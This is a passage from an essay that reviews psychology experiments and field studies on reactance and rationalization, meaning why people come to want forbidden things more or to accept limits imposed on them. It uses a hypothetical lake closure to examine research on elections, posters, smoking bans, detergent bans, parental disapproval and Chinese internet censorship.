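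Their explanation depends on the constant-sum principle, which holds that the connections between a means and its goals share a limited total strength. Suppose the brother connects swimming in the lake only with having fun, at a strength of 10. If he starts to see it as exercise too, each connection might fall to 5, and the lake will seem less useful for either purpose. But if swimming there also harms his goal of staying out of trouble, that connection is negative. If it is −3, the connection with fun has to rise to 13 to keep the total at 10. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how an act could seem like more fun because it is against the rules. Schumpe and Leander give the example of ice cream, which seems more enjoyable the worse it is for one's diet.

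This explanation works only if the person has a goal that the forbidden act would harm. A teenager who wants to please her parents has such a goal. A brother who doesn't care what the council thinks has none, yet one would expect him to react most strongly. The explanation is also hard to apply to the best of the early experiments, because wanting a record that failed to arrive breaks no rule and endangers nothing.

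A further difficulty arises when the forbidden act becomes a way of asserting one's autonomy, a motive that Schumpe and Leander think often drives reactance. Swimming in the lake would then serve both fun and independence. The constant-sum principle implies that this second purpose should weaken the link between swimming and fun. The brother might want to swim there more than before, but he should see it as a less effective way to enjoy himself. That would at least be consistent with the cookies, which became more desirable without tasting any better.

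The theory predicts that if people value a forbidden act as a means to an end, they will find it less attractive when they have another means to the same end. In an experiment that Schumpe and Leander describe, environmental activists watched a video of a violent protest group. Those who also saw peaceful methods thought the violent group less effective and were less inclined to join it. The researchers didn't measure reactance, however, so the result may show only that people prefer peaceful methods when they know of some. In a study by Shen (2015), readers of a threatening message about skin cancer reported less reactance when the message offered two ways to protect themselves instead of one.

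Schumpe and colleagues (2020) also gave some participants a decoy to react against, by letting them say what they thought of a different object before seeing an advertisement. These participants then felt less reactance towards the advertised product and liked it more. When the researchers warned participants that someone would try to persuade them, the participants vented more reactance on the decoy and became more willing to buy the product.

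If this works outside the laboratory, the council could soothe the brother by asking for his frank opinion of the new litter bins. That would count against the view that his objection expresses a considered love of freedom. An objection based on reasons should last, even after he has complained about the bins, until the council answers it or opens the lake.

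## Experiments on liking what one is stuck with

The closure might also change what Nora thinks of the pool, which is still open. Psychologists described this kind of change long before they tested it. In *Applications of Psychology*, Fred Moss (1929) lists thirteen normal ways people escape emotional conflicts. One is "sour grapes" and the next is "negative sour grapes". In the second, the fox finds only sour grapes, decides they are exactly what he wanted, stops looking for sweet ones, and tells the other foxes that sour grapes are best.

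Moss had the idea but did not mention lemons. Kay and colleagues take the phrase "sweet lemon" from a 1991 chapter by the psychologists McGuire and McGuire, who used it for events that seem more desirable once they seem more likely.

In one of Moss's examples, a rejected suitor can console himself with sour grapes, by deciding that the woman would have been expensive and domineering, or with a sweet lemon, by dwelling on the advantages of being a bachelor. Moss also describes a man who loses his job and tells himself that it was ruining his health and that a change of work will do him good. Moss calls this sour grapes, although only the first thought belittles what the man lost. Experimenters have had the same trouble telling sour grapes from sweet lemons.

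### Before the election

Voters liked Ronald Reagan more just after he won the 1980 presidential election, and liked Jimmy Carter less after he lost it. They may have been adapting to the result, but they may also have been responding to press coverage or to how each man behaved afterwards. In surveys taken before an election, people who favour a candidate tend to expect him to win, but this may be wishful thinking rather than adaptation to the result they expect.

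Kay and colleagues avoided both problems by changing people's expectations before the result was known. In the week before the 2000 election between George W. Bush and Al Gore, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each questionnaire gave a forecast from experts who had supposedly predicted the last four presidential elections to within 1 per cent. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a 51–43 win for Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for Bush. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's election would be, from 1 to 9.

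The table shows how the ratings changed as a candidate's chances improved. The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if the forecasts made no difference, and researchers usually look for a value below .05.

| | Rating of Bush as his chances rose | Rating of Gore as his chances rose |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Rose (p < .001) | Rose (p < .001) |
| Democrats | Rose a little (p = .07) | Rose (p < .05) |
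| Nonpartisans | No significant trend | No significant trend |

Republicans thus viewed a Gore presidency more favorably when they expected Gore to win, and a Bush presidency less favorably when they expected Bush to lose. The evidence that Democrats warmed to Bush is weaker. The test statistic printed in the paper for this effect is far too large for the reported p-value of .07, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

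The ratings of the opposing candidate are more informative. Elster and the economist George Loewenstein had suggested that people savour likely good events and dread likely bad ones. Savouring, without any rationalization, could explain why Republicans rated Bush higher when he seemed likely to win. But dread should have made them rate Gore lower when he seemed likely to win, and they instead rated him higher.

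Kay and colleagues think nonpartisans showed no trend because they cared less about the outcome and so had less need to adjust their preferences to it. If respondents had simply been following the crowd, one would expect the forecasts to sway undecided people the most, but they did not. However, the researchers assumed, rather than measured, that nonpartisans cared less, and partisans and nonpartisans may have differed in other ways.

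### A rise in tuition

The second study varied how much was at stake. Each of 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition over the next three years. The change was either an increase or a decrease, and either very large or small. Students rated its desirability from 1 to 15.

The students minded a very large increase less when it was more likely, and they wanted a very large decrease less when it was less likely. Likelihood did not significantly affect their ratings of small changes. The students answered anonymously, so they had less reason to try to impress anyone. They also could not learn what other students wanted from a forecast about the trustees, whereas people who read the election forecasts had also learned how others would vote.

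This helps explain some earlier failures to find sweet lemons. McGuire and McGuire had found no rationalization when they asked students about events the students may not have cared about, such as a rise in ticket prices for major sports. In a 1982 lottery experiment by Tom Pyszczynski, people with a better chance of winning found the prize more attractive, but only if it was large.

The statements gave no amounts, so a student who read that a "very large" increase was 80 per cent likely may have imagined a smaller one than a student who read that it was 20 per cent likely. That could explain why likely increases seemed less bad, but not why likely decreases seemed more attractive, since imagining a smaller decrease should have made it less attractive.

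Neither study tested people who were already stuck with something. Rationalization may increase once an expected outcome takes effect, as Kristin Laurin found in the three field studies of *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018).

### Choices that cannot be undone

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) studied people judging things they already had. They taught Harvard students to print their own photographs, then asked each student to keep one of two prints and give up the other. Some students had a few days to swap. For the rest, the choice was final because the experimenter was sending the other print to England straight away.

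Over the next few days, students who couldn't swap came to prefer the print they had kept by a wider margin than students who could. The researchers excluded the only student who asked to swap, and the main comparison involved just 25 people. The students also knew before choosing whether they could swap, so those with a final choice may have chosen more carefully.

A second experiment removed that problem. Students ranked nine art posters and could take home either their third or their fourth choice. The experimenter waited until they had picked one to tell them whether they could exchange it during the next month. They spent fifteen minutes writing about the posters and then ranked them again. The 14 students who could not exchange their poster moved it up by an average of 0.71 places, while the 15 who could exchange theirs moved it down by 0.07.

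Careless first rankings don't readily explain the difference between the two groups. If a student ranked the posters carelessly, the chosen poster might rise in the second ranking because the student had preferred it all along. Twelve of the 29 students did choose the poster they had ranked fourth over the one they had ranked third, but these students were about equally common in both groups.

The experimenter's wording is a more serious worry. She told students with a final choice that she wanted to check that they were sure, which invited them to reaffirm it. She told the others that it was no problem if they changed their minds, which may have made them doubt their choice. A better test would use the same neutral wording for both groups.

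Gilbert and Ebert's results also need repeating with more people, since the difference between the two poster groups was barely significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Other research on how people feel after a choice has had mixed success. FORRT's *Washing Away Postdecisional Dissonance* lists a failed 2018 replication of a 2010 experiment by Lee and Schwarz. That experiment did not compare final choices with changeable ones, so the failure is not direct evidence against Gilbert and Ebert's results.

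One proposed mechanism for all these effects is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash with each other or with what one has done. People reduce this discomfort by changing an attitude. According to Leon Festinger's popular article *Cognitive Dissonance*, the theory rests on experiments in which people usually did not find what they lacked more appealing than what they had. But Gilbert and Ebert point out that the theory could also have explained the opposite result, because people who decline a chance to swap have in a sense chosen twice, which might give them more reason to justify their choice.

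### A cost that people don't foresee

In both experiments, Gilbert and Ebert asked other students to predict how they would feel, and these students did not expect the chance to swap to make any difference. When the researchers described the poster experiment to another 89 students, 66 per cent said they would rather be in the group that could exchange its posters, which was the less satisfied group.

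This preference need not be foolish. A chance to swap protects people from bad mistakes, and they may enjoy simply having it. Gilbert and Ebert accept both points but argue that people overlook one of the drawbacks.

According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), people are generally good at predicting whether an event will make them feel better or worse, but they overestimate how strongly they will feel. Gilbert and Ebert's students made an unusual mistake in that they failed to predict any difference at all.

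If the same holds for limits that other people impose, how the council announces the closure could affect how much Nora comes to like the pool. She might grow content with the pool if the lake closed for good, but keep noticing its faults if the council reviewed the decision every month. That assumption is quite uncertain, because Nora did not choose the pool. Kay and colleagues studied outcomes people had not chosen and did not yet face, while Gilbert and Ebert studied things people had chosen and already owned. Nora's situation combines features of both.

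Outside the laboratory, the effect might appear in marriage. Montaigne thought that binding couples together weakened their affection. Gilbert and Ebert cite the psychologist David Myers, who observed that easier divorce should have raised the average satisfaction of American couples by removing the unhappiest ones. Satisfaction had instead fallen every year for 25 years, and Myers suggested that the possibility of leaving might be to blame. His explanation contradicts Montaigne's view but is hardly better supported, because people's expectations of marriage also changed a great deal over the same period.

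### Telling sweet lemons from sour grapes

Asking Nora which place she prefers can't show whether she has come to like the lake less or the pool more. Asking how much she prefers it doesn't help either. If she first rated the lake 7 and the pool 5, the pool would end up one point ahead whether the lake fell to 4 or the pool rose to 8.

Gilbert and Ebert's photography students marked how much more they liked one print than the other. The students who couldn't swap may have come to like the print they kept or to dislike the one they gave up.

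Rankings have a similar defect, because one poster can rise only if another falls. If a student's chosen poster rises from fourth to third by passing the one she turned down, she may just like the other one less than before. If it rises from third to second, it passes a poster she was never offered, which looks more like a sweet lemon. The average of 0.71 places combines both kinds of move.

Besides separate ratings of each option before and after the limit, a researcher needs a comparison group with no limit, since ratings drift anyway. None of these experiments does all of this:

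| | Separate rating for each option | Same people before and after | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election survey | Yes | No | People who read of a tie |
| Tuition study | One option per person | No | People who read other odds |
| Photographs | No | Yes | People who could swap |
| Posters | No, ranks only | Yes | People who could swap |

The election survey comes closest to separating sweet lemons from sour grapes, because everyone rated both candidates. It shows that a disliked candidate can gain appeal, which sour grapes alone would not explain. But every group saw a forecast, so the steady trend across the five versions could mean either that Republicans warmed to Gore when he seemed likely to win or that they liked him even less than usual when he seemed likely to lose.

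### Whether people notice, and whether it lasts

Two days after the darkroom session, Gilbert and Ebert told the photography students that others had worked under the opposite rule, and asked whether they would rather have been in that group. On a scale from 1 (glad to be in their own group) to 9 (wishing they were in the other), students who could swap averaged 4.75 and students who couldn't averaged 4.58. Those who couldn't swap liked their prints better but were no happier with their situation, which suggests that the students did not realize the rule had affected them. With so few students, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

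The idea that people don't notice their own rationalizing dates back to at least 1927, when Kimball Young wrote in *Source Book For Social Psychology* that people are only partly conscious of much of it, though by "rationalization" he meant giving acceptable reasons for one's conduct in place of the real ones. System justification theory, on which Kay and colleagues drew, similarly holds that people have a motive to defend existing social arrangements and are often unaware of that motive, according to ISSEP's *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*.

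A person may fail to notice an influence and still be able to accept it once she learns of it. Colburn's test of autonomy is whether the explanation for a preference would still hold if the person knew it. To apply this test, Gilbert and Ebert would have had to tell students that the finality of their choice had made them fonder of their prints, then ask them to rate the prints again. A student might reply that she had talked herself into liking the print, or that she was glad to like it whatever the reason.

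The experiments provide little evidence about what happens when alternatives return. Gilbert and Ebert did test what happens when alternatives disappear. They questioned the photography students again at least four days after the chance to swap had expired. The ratings had barely changed, and students who had once been able to swap still seemed less attached to their prints, though the difference from their original ratings was now only marginally significant (p = .06). Keeping one's options open for a while may therefore have effects that last after the options are gone. Several weeks later, the researchers let all the students collect the print they had given up, but the paper reports no ratings from then, so we don't know whether those with a final choice still preferred the print they had kept.

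People may also have described things more favourably without enjoying them more. The election and tuition studies can't rule this out, because their participants rated events that had not happened. Gilbert and Ebert's students did own something, and the researchers took their answers to reflect real satisfaction. But the students gave those answers to the person who had watched them choose, and those who couldn't undo their choice had more reason to insist that it was a good one.

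Behaviour would be more convincing evidence of liking than ratings. Researchers could visit the students a year later to see which posters were still on the wall, or offer them a few dollars to exchange one. Nora's rating of 8 for the pool would be more convincing if she also stayed an extra twenty minutes when nobody was asking her opinion.

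## When people resist a limit and when they come to accept it

When Nora's brother reads that the council has closed the lake, a psychologist who studies reactance would expect him to want the lake more, while one who studies rationalization would expect him to find reasons why the closure is for the best. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) illustrates this conflict with a hypothetical National Hockey League ban on fighting. Reactance would lead players to insist on how much fighting matters to them, and rationalization would lead them to accept the ban.

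The three researchers proposed that people rationalize a restriction that seems absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent, and react against one that they might still avoid. A restriction is not absolute if it has exceptions, still needs approval, is hard to enforce, or could soon be repealed.

### A speed limit and a phone ban

In the first of two experiments, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. The other students also read that their government had decided to lower the limits. Some read that the law would definitely take effect, and others that it would take effect only if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

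Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the control group did (p = .04), while those who thought it was only likely viewed them less favourably (p = .06). The two effects were about equally strong among students who drove often and absent among those who seldom drove, which makes sense if people change their attitudes because they have something to defend or get used to.

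But the students could also have been judging the law's merits, since a law that still needs a vote sounds more controversial than one that is sure to pass. To address this, the researchers asked 258 Americans to read about the dangers of using a phone while driving in either the United States or India. Most also read about a planned ban, which was certain, very likely or somewhat likely to take effect. The participants rated how important it was to them to use a phone while driving and how much they would mind being unable to. Those who read about India received the same hints about the ban's support, but the ban would not affect them.

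The table shows how important phone use was to people who expected a ban in the United States:

| Ban in the United States | Compared with the same ban in India | Compared with no ban in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Less important (p = .001) | Less important (p = .06) |
| Very likely | More important (p = .04) | More important (p = .10) |
| Somewhat likely | More important (p = .03) | More important (p = .02) |

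Most of the p-values printed in the paper are smaller than those in the table, because the paper treats each comparison as if it involved four groups instead of two. The table corrects this using the paper's test statistics. The contrast between certain and uncertain bans still holds after the correction. All the differences are in the predicted direction, but there is weaker evidence that a certain ban makes people value the freedom less than they did to begin with, or that an uncertain ban makes them value it more.

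The second experiment is also more relevant to counteradaptive preferences, because participants rated the thing they were about to lose rather than the law.

Participants reacted about equally to the two uncertain bans, so even a slim chance of escape may be enough to provoke resistance. But with only about 32 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gradual change. It also varied only how certain the ban was, so it didn't test whether people respond the same way to partial or temporary bans.

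The hypothesis seems to conflict with the election and tuition studies by Kay and colleagues, in which people minded unwelcome outcomes less the more likely those outcomes became, even though none was certain. A student told that a tuition increase was 80 per cent likely could still hope to avoid it. But reactance requires the loss of a freedom that people believe they have, and no student believed she was free to set her own tuition.

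### The day a limit takes effect

Participants in these experiments only read about laws that might come. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin surveyed people a few days before and a few days after three real changes. People often warm to a law over several years, but in that time they also see how it works and hear new arguments. The short gap between surveys leaves little time for either. People surveyed just before a ban starts already know it is coming, so the news can't explain a shift in opinion as soon as the ban starts. The most likely explanation is that the ban is now in force.

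The first change was San Francisco's 2014 ban on the sale of plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban took effect and 50 the following week, and the second group viewed it more favourably. The groups were small and made up of different people, recruited through Facebook advertisements, so their views may have differed even before the ban took effect.

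In 2015, Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant and bar patios. Before the ban, Laurin asked smokers there how much of their smoking they did in various places. Two days before it began, 127 of them answered again, and their answers had not changed. Another 121 answered again two days after it began, and said they had done less of their smoking in the prohibited places than they had first reported.

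The smokers lowered their estimate of how often they had smoked on patios, and so of how much they had lost. This differs from sour grapes because they did not say that smoking there was unpleasant. Nora could likewise play down her loss by telling the council in September that she had hardly ever gone to the lake anyway. But the smokers may have been reluctant to admit to something that had just become illegal, or two days of obeying the law may have affected how they thought of their habits.

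The third study is the strongest because Laurin surveyed the same 621 Americans three times and published her analysis plan in advance. They gave their opinion of Donald Trump's presidency in early December 2016, in mid-January, and within three days of his inauguration. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many had become more positive as had become more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports the same pattern among people who had preferred another candidate and among those who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration. People who said they had learned nothing new about him also became more positive, so new information is a less likely explanation.

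Almost everyone already knew in mid-January that Trump would take office, so the change can't have come from greater certainty. Laurin thinks people feel more stuck with something once it becomes part of the present. In her data, approval seemed to increase because the presidency had come to feel more real. But this is a correlation, and warming to Trump may instead have made his presidency feel more real.

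Laurin concludes that opinion polls will overestimate how much opposition a new policy will meet. Her surveys ended within about a week of each change, so they can't show how long the improvement lasts. The improvement may also depend on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after Roe v. Wade, but that attitudes shifted less after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage.

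### Opposition a year later

Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, looked at longer periods. They first analysed 2005 and 2006 surveys of 49,674 Europeans about smoking bans. Belgium, Scotland and Spain banned smoking in indoor workplaces between the surveys. Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change* reports that average opposition, on a four-point scale, fell by 6 per cent in Belgium and 17 per cent in Scotland, but did not fall significantly in Spain.

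The researchers suggest that the debate continued in Spain because its smoking ban was only partial. That fits the finality hypothesis, since smokers who keep some freedom may hope to recover the rest. But this explanation was made after the fact and concerns only one of the three countries. The debate might also have continued because a partial ban is less likely to produce the cleaner air that might win people over.

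The researchers then ran six experiments with 4,629 people in Britain and Germany. Some participants read that a policy would start in a year, and others read that it had started a year earlier. The policies included taxes on cars, alcohol and meat, a vaccine mandate, a speed limit on German motorways, and a ban on driving to work. Participants rated their anger at the government from 1 to 6, and in some experiments also rated their frustration and how restricted they felt.

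On average, people resisted a policy 16 per cent less when it was already in force than when it was only planned. If they gave a planned policy a resistance score of 3.5, for example, they would give an existing one about 2.9. The difference was larger for the vaccine mandate than for the speed limit, and larger for the taxes on cars and alcohol than for the meat tax. In the vaccine and speed-limit experiments, the difference appeared whether or not people generally supported such measures.

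To explain the difference, Granulo and colleagues looked at what people focused on. Those who read about a future ban on driving to work thought more about their personal losses, and less about the benefits to society, than those who read about an existing ban. Asking people to write about their losses increased their resistance, while telling them about the intended benefits reduced it. The researchers say in the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) that people facing a change pay attention to the change itself, and can judge the new situation more impartially once the change is over.

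This explanation doesn't require rationalization. Nora might be angry in June because she is thinking about her evening swims, and calmer the next summer because she is thinking about the birds that now nest on the shore, without deceiving herself about either. It is harder to say whether she has become more impartial. She may have been exaggerating her loss in June, but she may also have forgotten by the next summer how much she enjoyed the lake.

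Nobody in Britain had lived for a year under a ban on driving to work, so the participants had to imagine it. They may have assumed that a policy that had lasted a year must be working reasonably well. Laurin and colleagues used India to rule out this sort of inference. The ratings also measure anger at the government, not desire for what it restricts.

Resistance doesn't always fade. *Trust keeps anger at bay* followed an initial sample of 6,901 people through six surveys on the measles vaccine mandate that Germany introduced in 2020. Reactance was low but stable, and attitudes towards the mandate became more negative. People who reacted more strongly at first were less likely to get other, voluntary vaccines later. Reactance that starts low can't fall very far, and Germans were also arguing about Covid vaccination in those years, which may have turned them against mandates in general. Even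 so, these people lived under a real mandate, and time alone did not reconcile them to it. The *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions* found that support for some British schemes to promote walking and cycling rose once they were in place, but not in every social group. It also found little data from after the changes.

### The record that never arrived

The finality hypothesis is hardest to reconcile with the experiment by Brehm and colleagues in which students came to like a record more after hearing that it had not arrived. No vote was pending, so the loss should have seemed final. Brehm's own theory can explain the result because it covers lost freedoms as well as threatened ones.

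Laurin and colleagues reply that the students could still have bought the record in a shop. They argue that few, if any, reactance experiments involve absolute restrictions, since people who resent a bossy health message, for example, can still ignore it. The two-year-olds who went for the toy behind the high barrier could also walk round it.

That is a reasonable reply, but people can get round almost any limit. Many drivers break phone bans, for example. If the students had not really lost the record, since they could buy it elsewhere, then drivers should not really have lost the freedom to phone, since they can still do it illegally. Laurin and colleagues suggest that people's perceptions may matter more than the objective facts. To test the hypothesis fairly, researchers would therefore need to measure how final a limit seems to people before measuring what they want. Otherwise they could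 call any limit final when people accept it and avoidable when they don't.

Researchers could also repeat the record experiment, telling some students that a local shop stocked the missing record and others that no more copies existed. If people stop resisting a limit when it is final, the record should become more appealing only to the first group. Telling students that no more copies existed would also make the record seem rare, so the experiment would again need students who had never expected to choose, to show how much rarity alone adds to the record's appeal.

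Perhaps the students also had less reason to approve of a restriction caused by a shipping error. Everyone in the speed-limit experiment had read that lower limits would make cities safer, which gave them a good reason to favour the law. The students could have decided that the record was dull, as the fox did with the grapes, but they had no way to persuade themselves that its absence was a good thing. The safety argument can't be the complete explanation, because participants who thought the law was merely likely had read it too, and they became less favourable. But people may need both a limit that looks final and a reason to accept it. Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalize every absolute restriction, and give the example of a government that suddenly announced it would arrange all marriages.

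### Giving up and giving in

The psychologists Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm proposed in 1975 that resistance can turn into helplessness. When something gets in their way, people who expect to control an outcome try harder at first. If they keep failing, they conclude that they can't control it and stop trying.

In *Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems*, Mikulincer (1988) tested when failure makes people try harder and when it makes them give up. He gave undergraduates one unsolvable problem, four or none, and compared students who tended to blame themselves when things went wrong with those who tended to blame circumstances. After one unsolvable problem, the self-blamers were more frustrated and hostile than the others and did better on the next task. After four, they felt more incompetent and did worse. However, Peggy Thoits describes the evidence from experiments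 on uncontrollable events as inconsistent.

On this account, the students with the missing record were still at the first stage, because they had only just lost the choice and had not yet tried and failed to get it back. However, the people who read about a phone ban that was certain to take effect valued phoning less straight away, even though they had not tried and failed either. Perhaps they had never expected a say in the law, whereas the experimenter had promised the students a choice.

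Helplessness also differs from acceptance. If the brother gives up climbing the fence after the council has raised it three times, he may still rate the lake 8 and wish he were there. If he had rationalized the limit, he would rate the lake lower or think better of the fence. He stays away from the lake in both cases, so the council could mistake his helplessness for acceptance.

In *Response to restrictive policies*, the same team (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) offered another way to reconcile reactance with rationalization. People resisted a policy only when the experimenters had directed their full attention to how restrictive it was. When the experimenters did not point this out, or pointed it out but gave people something else to think about, people endorsed the policy and played down the freedom they were losing. This suggests that people accept a restriction by default and need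 to give it some thought before they resist it.

Paying more attention to a restriction doesn't necessarily make the defiant person more autonomous, because someone can focus fully on one side of a question without thinking it through. Granulo and colleagues found that people were angrier when they concentrated on what they would lose. Attention and finality may also be connected, because people have more reason to think about a ban that might still fail. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to direct people's full attention to a restriction they believed was certain. They should resist it if attention is what matters, and rationalize it if finality is.

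Defiance and acceptance may serve the same need. Knight, Tobin and Hornsey argue in *From fighting the system to embracing it* that people prone to reactance are especially keen to regain a sense of control, and sometimes do so by defending the social system they live in. If so, the person who protests loudest against a council's rule could later praise the council.

### One lake, two notices

Suppose the notice on the fence says that the council will review the closure in October. The brother, who gave the lake 4 in May, now gives it 8. If the notice had said that the lake was closed for good, he might have given it 3. These scores are invented, but the experiments suggest a difference in this direction. He can't swim in the lake in July in either case, so his feasible set is the same, but the set he expects to have later differs. Elster's definitions leave out this difference because they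 refer only to what is feasible now. The same feasible set can therefore go with an adaptive preference under one notice and a counteradaptive preference under the other.

He learns nothing about the lake from either notice. If he rates the water 8 because the council might reopen it and 3 because it won't, the same irrelevant influence affects both ratings, and he has no better claim to autonomy when he defies the council than when he gives in. *Rationalization*, from Laurin's UBC Magic Lab, states that people find it harder to rationalize when they can catch themselves doing it, which is a sign of covert influence by Colburn's test.

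The pattern has some merit, however. Laurin and colleagues open their paper with the Serenity Prayer, which asks for serenity to accept what one cannot change and courage to change what one can. Wanting the lake is useful to the brother while he can still influence the review, but only makes him miserable once he can't. He could reasonably plan to let his longing depend on his chances. As with Breakey's defence of adapting, though, this gives him a reason to stop longing for the lake but no reason to think badly of the water. This defence also doesn't fit the experiments very well, because the participants had no part in the vote, and people need patience more than courage when an outcome depends entirely on others.

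Whoever writes the notice can therefore influence what people want without changing what they can do. A council that wants a quiet summer has a motive to call the closure permanent, even if it hasn't decided whether it will be. The swimmers' association has the opposite motive, and may hint at a reopening it doesn't expect.

Laurin and colleagues apply the same idea to the uprisings that were spreading through the Middle East when they wrote. They suggest that citizens rationalize a regime's actions as long as the regime seems permanent, and may turn against it once they see similar regimes fall. If they are right, people could go from approval to fury even though their own government has done nothing new. But Laurin and colleagues did not test this, and a revolution in a neighboring country also makes it safer for people to admit a grievance they have had for years.

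## Evidence from real bans, censorship and parental disapproval

On 1 January 1972, Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of laundry detergents containing phosphates to reduce water pollution. Only a few popular brands came in a phosphate-free version, so shoppers had much less to choose from. Shoppers in Tampa, also in Florida, could still buy detergents with phosphates.

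### Detergent in Miami

Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, compared detergent ratings in Miami and Tampa. Seven to nine weeks after the ban began, interviewers asked 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa about the phosphate detergent they had used most in the previous six months. The women rated it from 1 to 11 on seven qualities, such as whiteness and stain removal. The Miami women gave higher average ratings on all seven.

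This looks like a forbidden fruit effect, but nobody interviewed the women before the ban, so those in Miami may always have thought more highly of their detergents. They had also just spent weeks using a less effective product, and Mazis accepted that the contrast might have raised their ratings of the old one.

He therefore relied more on a comparison within Miami. One manufacturer had quickly taken the phosphates out of all its brands, so its customers could keep buying the name they knew. Other manufacturers took months, and their customers had to switch brands. Everyone was using a new product, but the switchers had lost more choice and should have felt more reactance. Averaged over the seven qualities, the ratings were:

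| | Phosphate detergent (banned) | Phosphate-free detergent (allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| 44 Miami women who had to switch brands | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| 23 Miami women who kept their brand | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| 45 Tampa women | 8.0 | Not compared |

The switchers rated the banned detergents no higher than the other Miami women did, but they rated the remaining detergents lower. That is a counteradaptive shift, but it resembles Nora finding the pool dull, not her brother longing for the lake. The switchers' similar ratings of the banned detergents also weaken the comparison with Tampa. If reactance had raised the Miami women's opinion of phosphates, it should have raised the switchers' opinion most, because they had lost the most. Mazis suggests that the women already liked their old detergents too much for the ratings to rise, but an average of about 8 out of 11 left some room.

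Resentment of the ban may not even explain the switchers' low opinion of the new detergents. The other women still had a familiar label on the box and may have judged the powder by it. A switcher might have rated a replacement just as low if her favourite brand had gone bankrupt. Mazis found no significant differences between the ratings of the various phosphate-free brands, so the switchers probably hadn't ended up with worse powder. But this finding doesn't show whether they resented the county's ban or missed their old brand.

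Some households avoided the ban by smuggling detergent in from neighbouring counties or by hoarding it beforehand. Mazis made no predictions about these households, because they may already have been especially fond of phosphates. Hoarding also makes sales figures misleading, since a family that uses one box a month may buy six in December without liking the detergent any better.

### Parents and lovers

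The best-known claim about forbidden fruit outside the laboratory is the Romeo and Juliet effect. Driscoll, Davis and Lipetz gave it that name in 1972, when they reported that couples who experienced more parental interference over time also came to love each other more. According to In-Mind's *Does parental disapproval lead to love or dissolution?*, the study followed dating and married couples for six to ten months.

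The interference may not have caused the love. Parents who ignore a passing romance may start to object when the couple grow closer and talk of marriage. And if some couples separate under pressure, the couples left for the second survey will tend to be the more devoted ones.

In *Revisiting the Romeo and Juliet Effect*, Sinclair, Hood and Wright (2014) asked 396 people the original questions twice, three to four months apart. People who reported more interference reported less love, commitment and trust. Love and commitment did not rise when interference increased. Among dating couples, an increase in interference went with less trust and more criticism, which reproduced two less famous results from 1972. PsyPost adds that early interference predicted less love and commitment four months later among married couples, but did not predict a difference in either among dating couples.

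Sinclair and colleagues also combined 22 studies, including their own, and found that people whose family and friends approved of the relationship felt, on average, moderately more love and commitment. However, UC Davis' *Parents and Friends Have Opposite Effects on Young Lovers* reports the sociologist Diane Felmlee's view that students whose parents strongly disapprove will feel even more in love. But according to Sinclair and colleagues, her results showed that parental disapproval made a break-up less likely only when friends approved, so the friends' support may have mattered more than the parents' opposition.

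The new study was limited by covering a shorter period than the original and by recruiting people online, whereas Driscoll and his colleagues had worked with couples in a long-running marriage project. Both studies measured interference by asking how often partners told each other that their parents were interfering or were a bad influence. Someone who is unhappy with her husband may complain more about his mother, even if his mother has done nothing new. Reported interference would then be associated with less love, whatever the real effect of interference.

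The study was also a doubtful test of forbidden fruit, because its participants were 32 on average and nearly half were married. Their parents could disapprove but could hardly forbid the relationship. Under reactance theory, even mild pressure is a threat to freedom, so the theory still predicts some resistance. But the parents may also have noticed a real problem with the partner, and repeated family quarrels make a relationship less pleasant. Disapproval could make a partner slightly more attractive and the relationship much harder. On balance, the evidence gives parents no reason to expect that objecting to a partner will make their child love that partner more.

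### Instagram and foreign news in China

Findings on Chinese censorship appear to conflict. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and found that access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive news. In a draft of the article, Chen and Yang (2018) cite Hobbs and Roberts, who found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram, many users acquired tools for getting round censorship and then visited other blocked sites for the first time.

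China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. In a sample of posts tagged with locations in mainland China, the number of daily Instagram users fell from 6,368 to 3,376. Those who remained needed a virtual private network (VPN), which connects a user to the internet through a computer elsewhere. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth in China's iPhone download rankings. New Twitter accounts in the mainland sample increased by more than 600 per cent that day, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. There was no similar jump in Twitter use in Hong Kong, which had the protests but not the block.

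All of this can be explained without anyone having wanted Instagram more. Its total use fell by almost half, and the people who stayed were those who had been getting the most likes and comments. They had a habit and went to some trouble to keep it. The rush to Twitter can also be explained without a change of taste. A person who has installed a VPN for Instagram can open Twitter with almost no extra effort, so the block had enlarged these users' feasible set. Almost 80 per cent of the accounts the new Twitter users first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, so most of them had probably not come for forbidden politics, though some soon began to discuss it.

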